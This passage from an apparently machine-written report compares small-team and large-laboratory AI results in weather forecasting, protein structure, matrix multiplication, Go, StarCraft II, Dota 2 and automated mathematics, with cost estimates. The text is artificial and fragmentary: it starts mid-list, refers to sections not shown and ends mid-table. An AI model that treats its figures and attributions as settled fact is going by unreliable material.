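2. The processor runs nine rounds in which every mesh point exchanges information with its neighbours and updates its own numbers.
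3. The decoder passes the results back to the grid as a predicted change, which the program adds to the current weather.

The program then treats its prediction as the current weather and repeats the process. Twenty repetitions give a five-day forecast, in 0.8 seconds.

This kind of network, which works on points joined by links, is called a graph neural network. It suits a globe because the mesh spaces its points almost evenly, while a latitude-longitude grid crowds them near the poles. Neighbouring mesh points are about 330 km apart, so nine rounds let information travel roughly 3,000 km in each six-hour step.

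A program that forecasts well six hours ahead may still do badly over five days, because the errors in each prediction feed into the next. Keisler therefore trained his on chains of predictions, first one day long, then two, then three. He also measured each error relative to how much that quantity usually changes in three hours, which he found to be one of the most important choices. Otherwise he relied on many small experiments rather than ablations, and he could not explain some results, such as why starting with coarser, two-degree data gave better forecasts than using one-degree data throughout.

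Better hardware helped too. Keisler's GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory, while one of the two best earlier machine-learning forecasting programs used a GPU with 11. His program tracked between 50 and 2,000 times as many numbers as those two did, and he thought this was probably part of the reason it beat them.

### How it compared with the physics models

Keisler compared his forecasts for 2020 with those of ECMWF and the US Global Forecast System (GFS). His program was generally better than GFS and worse than ECMWF. In the paper's summary he calls it "comparable" to both, which is fair for a first attempt but leaves out that it ranked between them.

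The comparison also favoured the program in some ways. ECMWF and GFS had made their forecasts live, while Keisler made his afterwards, from starting data that could include observations from up to 12 hours after the forecast's start time. He tried to correct for this by counting each of his forecasts as six hours shorter. The test covered only regions outside the tropics, at a much coarser resolution than the physics models provide. Hexagonal patterns from the mesh began to appear in Keisler's forecasts beyond about six days.

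*Beyond Grid Data* (2024), a survey of graph networks in earth observation, identifies Keisler's program as the first graph network to come close to full-resolution physics models on two standard measures of temperature and pressure patterns. The program did not beat the best earlier method.

The $370 covers only the final run. If that was a tenth of the total computing cost, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, the total would have been about $3,700.

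The most expensive resource Keisler inherited, by far, was ERA5, a publicly funded reanalysis dataset that anyone can download. ECMWF produces it by combining decades of observations with a physics model to reconstruct the whole atmosphere hour by hour. Keisler's program was therefore trained on the output of the kind of system it was competing with, and it needed the same kind of system to supply the current weather before each forecast.

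Keisler also based much of his network design on a 2021 method for simulating physical systems, developed by Tobias Pfaff and three colleagues at DeepMind. Those three colleagues were soon working on their own weather forecasting model.

### What GraphCast added

DeepMind published that forecaster, GraphCast, in December 2022, ten months after Keisler's paper. It has the same three stages on a larger scale. The figures below come from Keisler's paper and *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022).

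| | Keisler's program | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1 | 18 |
| Grid spacing | 1° | 0.25° |
| Numbers predicted per step | 5 million | 236 million |
| Mesh points | 5,882 | 40,962 |
| Rounds of exchange | 9 | 16 |
| Network weights | 6.7 million | 36.7 million |
| Final training run | 5.5 days on 1 GPU | About 4 weeks on 32 TPUs |
| Compared with ECMWF | Generally worse | Better on 90% of measures |

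GraphCast's mesh also has links of different lengths. DeepMind started with a 12-point mesh and refined it six times, keeping the long links from each earlier version. Information can cross an ocean in a few rounds along these long links, while the short ones carry local detail.

Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast against HRES, ECMWF's most accurate single forecast, on 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and time ahead. GraphCast was better on 90.3% of them. Most of its losses were in the stratosphere, which is above most weather. GraphCast also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately than HRES from 18 hours to almost five days ahead.

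GraphCast still scored better on 88% of the measures after Lam and colleagues blurred both sets of forecasts, each by the amount that gave it the best score. They did this because learned forecasters can score well by being vague. A program trained to minimise its average error will smooth out a storm whose position is uncertain, because a sharp storm in the wrong place counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it occurred.

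GraphCast's final run used about 900 chip-days on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, which is more than 160 times as many chip-days as Keisler's. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $43,000, far more than Keisler's $370 but still within reach of a research grant. The price of the final run therefore does not explain well why a company beat ECMWF's model and Keisler did not. GraphCast's 18 authors and the cost of experimenting at that scale probably mattered more.

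National weather services soon built on these methods, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) treats this quick adoption as a sign of the result's importance. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) adapts DeepMind's trained network to Canada's own weather data. It also cites a version of GraphCast that the US weather agency runs on GFS data, and AIFS, ECMWF's own learned forecaster. Keisler had already tried forecasting from GFS data on a small scale. In one example, his program predicted how the next official forecast would change, 22 minutes before the agency published it.

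### Protein contacts before AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species can suggest which pairs touch. Enough correctly identified contacts largely determine the shape.

Academic programs such as Phyre2 and I-TASSER were among the leaders at the protein structure prediction contest CASP until 2016, according to *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, a virology paper that reviews the contest's history. In January 2017, Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago published a much better way to predict contacts between a protein's amino acids.

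Earlier neural networks predicted whether two amino acids were in contact from a small window around the two. They could not beat MetaPSICOV, a simpler program that combined several statistical methods. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*, used the whole protein at once. Their first network processed the chain as a sequence. A second network combined the first's output with evolutionary information about every pair, and processed the table of all pairs much like an image. Both were residual networks, a design from image recognition that adds each block's input back to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

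A review of the field, *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, calls this the breakthrough in contact prediction. The paper behind the breakthrough had five authors and came out before DeepMind entered CASP. A small academic group therefore had the central idea first, although contacts are only one step towards a complete structure.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

The 2018 version of AlphaFold improved the accuracy of predicted protein backbones by more than 20% in the hardest category, proteins with little similarity to any known structure. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won the CASP prediction contest by a much larger margin, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI in drug discovery. Some of its predictions had errors close to those expected in laboratory measurements. DeepMind made this last and largest advance in protein structure prediction, and no small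 team had done anything comparable.

DeepMind also built on a great deal of earlier work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* attributes the recent progress of evolutionary methods to the growing number of structures in the public Protein Data Bank, the rapid expansion of genome sequencing, and deep learning. Academic laboratories had spent decades determining those structures by experiment, and no account of AlphaFold's computing includes the cost of that work.

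DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 contest but did not immediately release the program. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington then built its own system, RoseTTAFold, around related ideas. It has three tracks, for the amino-acid sequence, the distances between pairs of amino acids, and their positions in space. The tracks repeatedly exchange results, so a guess about the shape can correct a guess about the distances, and vice versa.

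Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) report in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* that by July 2021 RoseTTAFold's accuracy was approaching that of AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had already shown that such accuracy was possible and roughly how to achieve it. Building RoseTTAFold from that outline in about half a year was impressive, but it did not match AlphaFold 2. The paper also has 32 authors, so RoseTTAFold is evidence of how quickly universities can follow a company rather than of what a small team can do first.

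### AlphaTensor and the multiplication game

In mathematics a small team responded to DeepMind even faster. The problem was how to multiply two square matrices, which are tables of numbers, with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The usual method needs eight multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that needs seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method to multiply the matrices block by block, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

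DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*). The game starts with a three-dimensional table that records which products belong in which entries of the answer. Each move chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the table, and the game ends when only zeros are left. Each move loses a point, so the highest-scoring game gives the scheme with the fewest multiplications.

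AlphaTensor has more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn in most of the interesting cases. It used AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and search, and also learned from 5 million artificial examples. These were easy to make because computing the table from a list of multiplications is simple, although the reverse is very hard.

AlphaTensor's best-known result was a scheme for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. For 5 × 5 matrices in the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the record from 98 multiplications to 96.

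Training took about a week, with 64 TPU cores for learning and 1,600 copies of the program playing on newer TPUs. If each copy had a chip to itself, that is about 31 TPU-years, or roughly $540,000 at $2 an hour.

### A reply within the month

DeepMind's AlphaTensor paper appeared on 5 October 2022. Before the end of the month, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer at the University of Linz had a scheme for multiplying 5 × 5 matrices with 95 multiplications. They announced it in a short note, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$* (2022), whose title begins with the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors.

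Their method uses no neural network. It takes a correct scheme and keeps changing it at random in ways that leave the answer the same. Suppose a scheme adds the product *ab* to output *c*, and *ab*′ to output *d*. The letter *a* stands for some sum of entries from the first matrix, and *b* and *b*′ for sums from the second. A "flip" replaces these two products as follows:

| | Product | What happens to it |
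|---|---|---|
| Before | *ab* | Added to *c* |
| | *ab*′ | Added to *d* |
| After | *a*(*b* + *b*′) | Added to *c* |
| | *ab*′ | Added to *d* and subtracted from *c* |

The extra *ab*′ in *c* cancels, so both outputs are unchanged. There are still two multiplications, but the new product may combine with others in ways the old one could not. For example, if a scheme contains *ab*, *ab*′ and *a*(*b* + *b*′), the third is the sum of the first two, so the scheme can drop that multiplication.

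The program makes random flips until it finds such a saving. It can take 100 million steps in minutes and uses almost no memory. For larger matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, kept a pool of 20,000 schemes that all used the same number of multiplications. They searched from randomly chosen members of the pool until they had 20,000 schemes with one multiplication fewer, then repeated the process from those.

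They searched in arithmetic modulo 2, where products are more likely to share a factor. They then used a standard technique to convert some of the results to ordinary arithmetic. The table shows the number of multiplications in the best scheme at each stage.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Kauers and Moosbauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
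| 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| 4 × 4 times 4 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4 × 4 times 4 × 5 | Ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |

The famous improvement from 96 to 95 multiplications is the weakest evidence of independence in the table, because the search, which took only seconds, started from AlphaTensor's scheme. When Kauers and Moosbauer started from the standard algorithm, they reached only 97.

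All their other results in the table started from the usual method. These include more than 100,000 different schemes for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, which was DeepMind's headline result. Fawzi and colleagues had written that, to their knowledge, no earlier approach could handle matrices of this size. A random walk on ordinary computers handled them, so the result did not require AlphaTensor to run more than a thousand game-playing programs for a week.

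Kauers and Moosbauer already knew that 47 was possible, which was a reason not to stop at 48. Kauers had also been publishing computer searches for such schemes since 2019. A colleague, Martina Seidl, lent them some of her computing power.

Small groups have kept the lead on many of these problems. Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, considered only symmetric schemes, which makes the search space much smaller. They used university computers to reduce the general record from 97 to 93 for 5 × 5 matrices and from 160 to 153 for 6 × 6. In September 2026 four people at Northeastern University reduced the record for 7 × 7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 to 245. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*, had rewritten the search to run entirely on a GPU, much as Straka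 and colleagues did with Generals.io. The search now runs over a billion steps per second on one GPU, about 380 times as many as the previous GPU program ran on 7 × 7 matrices.

These records are for small matrices of fixed size. OpenAI's result, published in 2026, is about how the amount of computation grows for very large matrices, which is a separate question.

### Discovery for $500

By 2025 DeepMind had moved to a more general system, AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs that search for better mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve shows the model its earlier attempts but does not train it further. In January 2026 a group of 11 authors, most of them at Stanford, NVIDIA or other US institutions, published TTT-Discover, which trains a language model on a single problem while the model is trying to solve it.

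Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, started with gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI had released for free. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose eight earlier solutions to build on. The rule resembles KataGo's search formula, but it values a solution by the best result it has led to rather than the average.
2. Have the model write 64 new programs from each, 512 in all.
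3. Run the programs and score the constructions they produce.
4. Adjust the model to make the highest-scoring attempts more likely.

The last step differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which tries to raise the average score. A mathematician needs only one record-breaking construction, and it doesn't matter if the other attempts are useless. TTT-Discover therefore weights an attempt with score *R* in proportion to

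$$e^{\beta R}$$

where β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. If four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 2, and β is 3, the best one gets 87% of the total weight. The program adjusts β as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one makes late improvements too faint to learn from.

After 50 rounds, the model has made 25,600 attempts. The run costs about $500 in rented computing.

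One test was a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that no difference between a number in the first group and one in the second occurs too often. The best split makes the count of the most common difference as small as possible, as a fraction of *n*, when *n* is very large. Two other tests, called autocorrelation inequalities, concern how evenly a function can spread out when it is combined with itself.

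| Method | Erdős problem (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, second version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 25,600 separate attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

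TTT-Discover set new records on the first two problems and fell short of AlphaEvolve on the third. The gains are tiny in absolute terms, but its improvement on the Erdős problem was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Anyone can easily verify the results by putting the published function into the formula and calculating the bound.

Outside mathematics, the system also wrote a GPU program for one of AlphaFold's core operations that ran in 2,198 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. In a second competition, it did not beat the best human programs.

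### Who paid for the model?

The $500 covers the last stage of training a model that had already cost somebody far more. The table shows how much the model could do without that last stage. On the Erdős problem, gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve's result with no extra training, by making 25,600 separate attempts. This accounts for about three-eighths of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve. On the first inequality, the same number of attempts did not reach the human record, so the extra training was essential there.

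With the same method and number of attempts, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller free model, failed to beat the best human result on the Erdős problem. This is further evidence that the $500 method needed a strong model to start from.

As a rough guide to the cost of such models, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 cost about $5.6 million. If training gpt-oss-120b cost only a tenth of that, it was still more than 1,000 times as expensive as one $500 run of TTT-Discover. The $500 also excludes the comparison runs, the other problems and salaries.

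OpenAI didn't train the model to solve Erdős's problem, and thousands of other people can use it for free. The $500 figure is the right one for a mathematician deciding whether to try one more problem, but it is a very misleading guide to whether a small group could have made the discovery without a large company.

Two projects from October 2026 try to make the last stage, adapting a model to a problem, even cheaper. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, leave the model unchanged and store what it has learned from its attempts in an external memory. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest strategies and uses a stronger, fixed model to write the solutions. Both reduce the cost of adaptation but still depend on models that others have pretrained.

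### Which results came first?

The table applies the tests from the beginning of the report to the main cases. Kauers and Moosbauer appear twice because only one of their results started from DeepMind's scheme.

| Result | Authors | Did it beat the best earlier method? | What had a large laboratory already published? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's forecaster | 1 | No, but it generally beat GFS | The network design, though not for weather | A first for graph networks |
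| Xu's contact prediction | 5 | Yes, for contacts | No comparable protein system | A first |
| RoseTTAFold | 32 | No | An outline of AlphaFold 2 | A fast follow-up |
| 5 × 5 scheme with 95 multiplications | 2 | Yes | The scheme it started from | A cheap follow-up |
| Other flip-graph records | 2 | Yes | Weaker schemes, found by a different method | Firsts |
| TTT-Discover | 11 | On two of the three problems above | AlphaEvolve and the pretrained model | A cheap follow-up with a new training method |

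Xu's network and the flip-graph records are the real counterexamples to the big-team explanation here, and both are narrow. Xu's network predicted contacts, which is one part of predicting a structure, and DeepMind was the first to predict whole structures well. In weather forecasting, too, one person came close to matching the physics model, and a company's team of 18 surpassed it within a year. A small group overtook DeepMind only in small matrix multiplication, where the search needed little enough computation to run on ordinary computers.

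## Go, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and mathematics: where large budgets came first

Large laboratories got further than anyone had before in Go, the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and proving open mathematical theorems. These cases best support the big-team explanation. The money bought something different in each, and in Go it bought less than the fame of the Lee Sedol match suggests.

### Go programs before AlphaGo

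For about ten years before AlphaGo, the best Go programs judged a position by playing it out to the end thousands of times with quick, partly random moves. Each playout is called a rollout, and the share of rollouts that Black wins serves as a rough value function. Monte Carlo tree search gives more rollouts to the moves that have done well so far. KataGo later used this search with a neural network in place of rollouts. Individuals and small groups wrote most of the pre-AlphaGo programs, including MoGo, CrazyStone and Pachi. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) rated the best of them as strong amateurs, considerably weaker than top professionals.

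The next advance came from networks that learned to predict the moves of good human players. CrazyStone, which relied on a large collection of patterns, predicted 35% of moves correctly. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, reached 44% in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). Maddison and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, trained a deeper network on 50 GPUs and reached 55%. Without any search, their network was about as strong as the Go program Pachi with 10,000 rollouts a move, but it won only 11% of its games against Pachi with 100,000.

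A year later, Tian and Zhu (2015) showed that the problem did not need fifty GPUs. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, they trained their program Darkforest on four GPUs in one machine for about two weeks, which would cost about $2,700 at $2 per GPU-hour. It predicted 57% of moves, hardly better than before, but its best version won 73% of its games against Pachi with 100,000 rollouts. They had trained it to predict the next three moves instead of one, used a collection of professional games, and carefully tuned the learning rate.

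With tree search added, Darkforest held a rank of 5 dan on the public server KGS. This is a strong amateur rank, and it matched the best other programs of the time apart from AlphaGo. Darkforest came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016 and, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), second in that year's UEC Cup, another contest for programs. Tian worked for Facebook, so this was a small project inside a large company, much like TD-Gammon at IBM.

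### What AlphaGo and AlphaZero added

By then AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It had the same two components as Darkforest, a move-predicting network and tree search, plus a second network that estimated who would win. DeepMind built it in four steps:

1. Train a policy to predict human moves, as Maddison and colleagues had done.
2. Improve the policy through self-play.
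3. Have the policy play 30 million games, take one position from each, and train the second network to predict the winner.
4. During play, average the second network's estimate with the result of a rollout.

Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same result, so a network trained on whole games would tend to memorise them. Taking only one position from each game prevented this. The third step produced a good value function for Go, which many researchers had thought impossible, according to Maddison and colleagues.

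AlphaGo cost surprisingly little to train. According to DeepMind's 2016 paper, training took about a month in total on 50 GPUs, which would cost roughly $70,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the cost of generating the 30 million self-play games used in training. The version that played Fan Hui ran on much more hardware, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. But a version running on a single machine with eight GPUs won 494 of 495 games against other programs. The larger version won only 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a difference of about 210 Elo points. The match hardware therefore does not explain AlphaGo's lead over the small-team programs.

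The budget for experiments may explain more of DeepMind's lead in Go. A group with one machine that needs two weeks per network can train 26 networks in a year. DeepMind could train that many at once, and it had many people to study the results (AlphaGo's paper has 20 authors). Even so, a university group with a good grant could have afforded to train a value network, which was the missing idea.

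AlphaZero dropped the human games and the rollouts, and learned only from its own searches. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network, and the Go run took 13 days. At $2 per TPU-hour, generating the games for Go would cost about $3.1 million, and no university had that much computing available for research on a board game.

Three researchers at University College London had the central idea at about the same time, though. Their method, Expert Iteration, published in 2017, also trains a network to imitate a tree search that the network itself guides. They tested it on Hex, a much simpler board game, a few months before DeepMind published the Go version. With its large budget, DeepMind showed that the idea was enough to pass the best humans in Go, starting from random play. Once that was known, KataGo took about two years to reduce the computing required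 to 1.4 GPU-years.

### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only the area near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar, published in 2019, started by imitating nearly a million human games. This training alone put it above 84% of ranked players.

Self-play then took place in a league. The main programs trained against every program in the league, including past versions. Other programs were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones, so that an exploitable strategy would keep losing until it changed. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note two further differences from OpenAI's approach. During training, AlphaStar's value function received the full game state, including information hidden from the policy. Statistics from human games also guided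 what AlphaStar built, which kept it from forgetting strategies that people use.

The AlphaStar league for StarCraft II trained 12 programs for 44 days, using 32 TPUs for each. That is about 46 TPU-years, which would cost at least $800,000 at $2 per TPU-hour, not counting the processors that ran the games. Each program had about 16,000 games in progress at any moment.

An early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each, but it could view all visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. When DeepMind added a camera, one of the professionals won the next game. The final version used a camera, had a cap on its actions, and used a separate network for each of the game's three races. It ranked above 99.8% of active players on the public ladder, which is Grandmaster level but not superhuman. This fits the "high professional" label that AI Impacts gives StarCraft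 programs.

Smaller projects have stayed well below this level:

- *TStarBots* (2018), from the Chinese company Tencent, presents two programs that beat all ten levels of the game's built-in opponent, three of which cheat. They played only one race, against the same race, on one map.
- *TStarBot-X* (2020), also from Tencent, builds on AlphaStar's league. Its program met Master and Grandmaster players, again with one race. It shows that a second company could follow DeepMind, which says little about small teams.
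- *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) is a better test of a small budget. After several days of training, its programs could compete with some of the built-in opponents on one map.
- *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) adapts language models on two GPUs and pits one against the built-in opponent's "Harder" setting, which is still amateur play.

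### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five play on one map, and a team wins by destroying a building in the other's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made around 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, about the usual length, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. For each decision it took in some 16,000 numbers and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions.

The method was ordinary except for its scale. OpenAI trained one network with Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Straka and colleagues later used for Generals.io, and ran a copy of it for each of the five heroes. The program played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It used neither search nor a league, but the team added rewards for things like gathering resources.

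The run took ten months, including 180 days of training, and used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. Judging by the batch sizes Berner and colleagues report, it used between 512 and 1,536 GPUs for learning. At $2 per GPU-hour, these would cost $4 million to $13 million, not counting the other machines that ran the games and chose the moves.

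In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. That is a small sample, since an equally good team would win both games a quarter of the time. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The human team quit in 3,140 of those wins. Without those games, the win rate was 99.0%. Most of the opponents were ordinary players, but 29 teams beat it.

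These results also come from a reduced version of the game. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let one player control several units. The program followed hand-written rules when buying items. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, a little faster than a typical person, and saw all the available information at once without having to click. It was probably superhuman at this version of Dota 2, but nobody has shown that it would have been superhuman at the full game.

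### How much of the Dota budget was necessary?

OpenAI kept changing the program and the game kept receiving updates, so the team had to move the partly trained network into a new design more than 20 times. It then trained a new network, called Rerun, entirely in the final set-up. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original's computing, and won over 98% of its games against the original. Most of the original computing had therefore gone into finding out what to build. Berner and colleagues say they could not have skipped this work, because the final set-up came out of the original ten months of training.

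Part of Rerun's budget went toward finishing sooner. Early in training, using eight times as much data per batch, and eight times as many machines, made learning only about 2.5 times as fast. Berner and colleagues estimated that with the smaller batch Rerun would have taken five months instead of two, and probably longer. Five months on 64 GPUs costs about $470,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, plus the cost of the machines that run the games. That is too much for most research grants, but far less than $13 million.

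The cost of running the games is harder to reduce. OpenAI ran Dota 2 at about half its normal speed because it could then run slightly more than twice as many copies. The game normally runs at 30 frames per second and the program acted on every fourth frame, so at half speed each copy produced fewer than four decisions per second. A single GPU can simulate 42.8 million turns of Generals.io per second. Collecting the 40 billion turns of the Generals.io run at Dota's pace would take a week with about 17,600 copies of the game running.

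Straka and colleagues got their speed by rewriting Generals.io, which has short rules. Dota 2's logic runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and its owner, Valve, keeps changing it, so a team of five is not going to rewrite it for a GPU. No small team appears to have published a program that plays full games of Dota 2 anywhere near professional level. Researchers also moved on after 2019, so the lack of such a program is weaker evidence than it seems that a small team couldn't build one.

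### 372 problems from one model

The strongest case for scale dates from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

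*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the release. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Forty-two percent have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a program might find by trying many candidates. Most are general proofs. One shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. Another shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

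The zeta result did not come from the standard one-prompt procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours. Some of the unformalised papers were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how one sign error invalidated a manuscript and two others that depended on it.

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result, not counting failures. OpenAI tried about 11 problems for every one on which it published something, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the real figure is $1,100 to $11,000, which a mathematics department could still afford. An earlier set of results looks even cheaper. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000.

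### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A second result, on the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, can be compared directly with earlier work by small groups. Multiplying two very large *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^ω operations. The school method gives an exponent of 3. Strassen's method of 1969 gives 2.81, and decades of further work, mostly by individuals and small groups, had lowered it to 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

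OpenAI has published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. With that exponent, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.76, compared with 5.17 at the old record and 8 for the school method. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof came in two halves. The first, from 2 October, showed that 9/4 is achievable over the complex numbers. The second, from 24 November, gives the argument that no lower exponent is possible, whatever kind of numbers the matrices contain.

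The second half is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose an algorithm did better than 9/4 by some fixed margin.
2. Then somebody could use it to compress, again and again, a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different.
3. A separate theorem shows that such networks cannot become cheaper than a certain limit.
4. Enough compression would break the limit, so the algorithm cannot exist.

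OpenAI states that it has formalised the exponent result in Lean. The paper also gives a lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every fixed matrix size *n* × *n*. For 5 × 5 matrices this bound is 19, below the 93 multiplications used by the best known general scheme, so it does not affect the records that small groups set with flip-graph searches.

Others matched the first half within weeks. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every kind of number. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit method. A few good mathematicians could evidently find the proof once they knew to aim for 9/4. But small groups had worked on the problem for more than 50 years without finding it, so neglect doesn't explain OpenAI's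 success.

### Why a small team could not have trained the model

OpenAI has not said what the model cost to train. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company's description of an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which was its strongest public model at the time. According to Constantin, the internal model wrote the 722 manuscripts. The final training run alone of DeepSeek's V3, a far weaker model from 2024, cost about $5.6 million, more than a small team with an ordinary grant could have paid.

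A small specialised program, like the one Kauers and Moosbauer used against AlphaTensor, could not have got around this. Every step of their search produced a correct scheme with a known number of multiplications, so the program could measure its progress. An unfinished proof has no such score. Lean can quickly check a finished proof and confirm that each step so far is valid, but it cannot show whether those steps are leading to a proof. The proof about matrices also went through sorting, geometry and networks that compare words, which a program built only for matrices would not have explored.

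Self-play from a random start fails in mathematics for a similar reason. Random strings of symbols almost never prove anything interesting, so the program would have almost no successes to learn from. Straka and colleagues solved that problem in Generals.io by starting the two generals a few steps apart. The equivalent in mathematics is a long series of easier problems, and human writing already contains one, from school exercises to research papers. Learning from all of it takes a large model and a lot of computing.

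The model also builds on a vast amount of earlier human writing. The model's paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Axios reports that OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow faced questions over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. This earlier work matters for credit, but it doesn't help the small team much, since everyone can read the published papers and only a few companies could train this model on them.

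A small team could use such a model if it had access. A panel of mathematicians advising OpenAI warned that private models risk creating a "two-tier system" in which laboratories get ahead of everyone else. The panel asked companies to stop testing hard problems on models that others can't use.

### Looking for a common cause

Four features might explain why large budgets came first in these domains. The table includes Stratego as a control because a team of five succeeded at it after a large laboratory had fallen short.

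| Domain | Slow simulator | Very long games or solutions | No cheap check partway | Broad training on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | No | No | Yes | No |
| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but human games |
| Dota 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mathematics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stratego | No | Yes | Yes | No |

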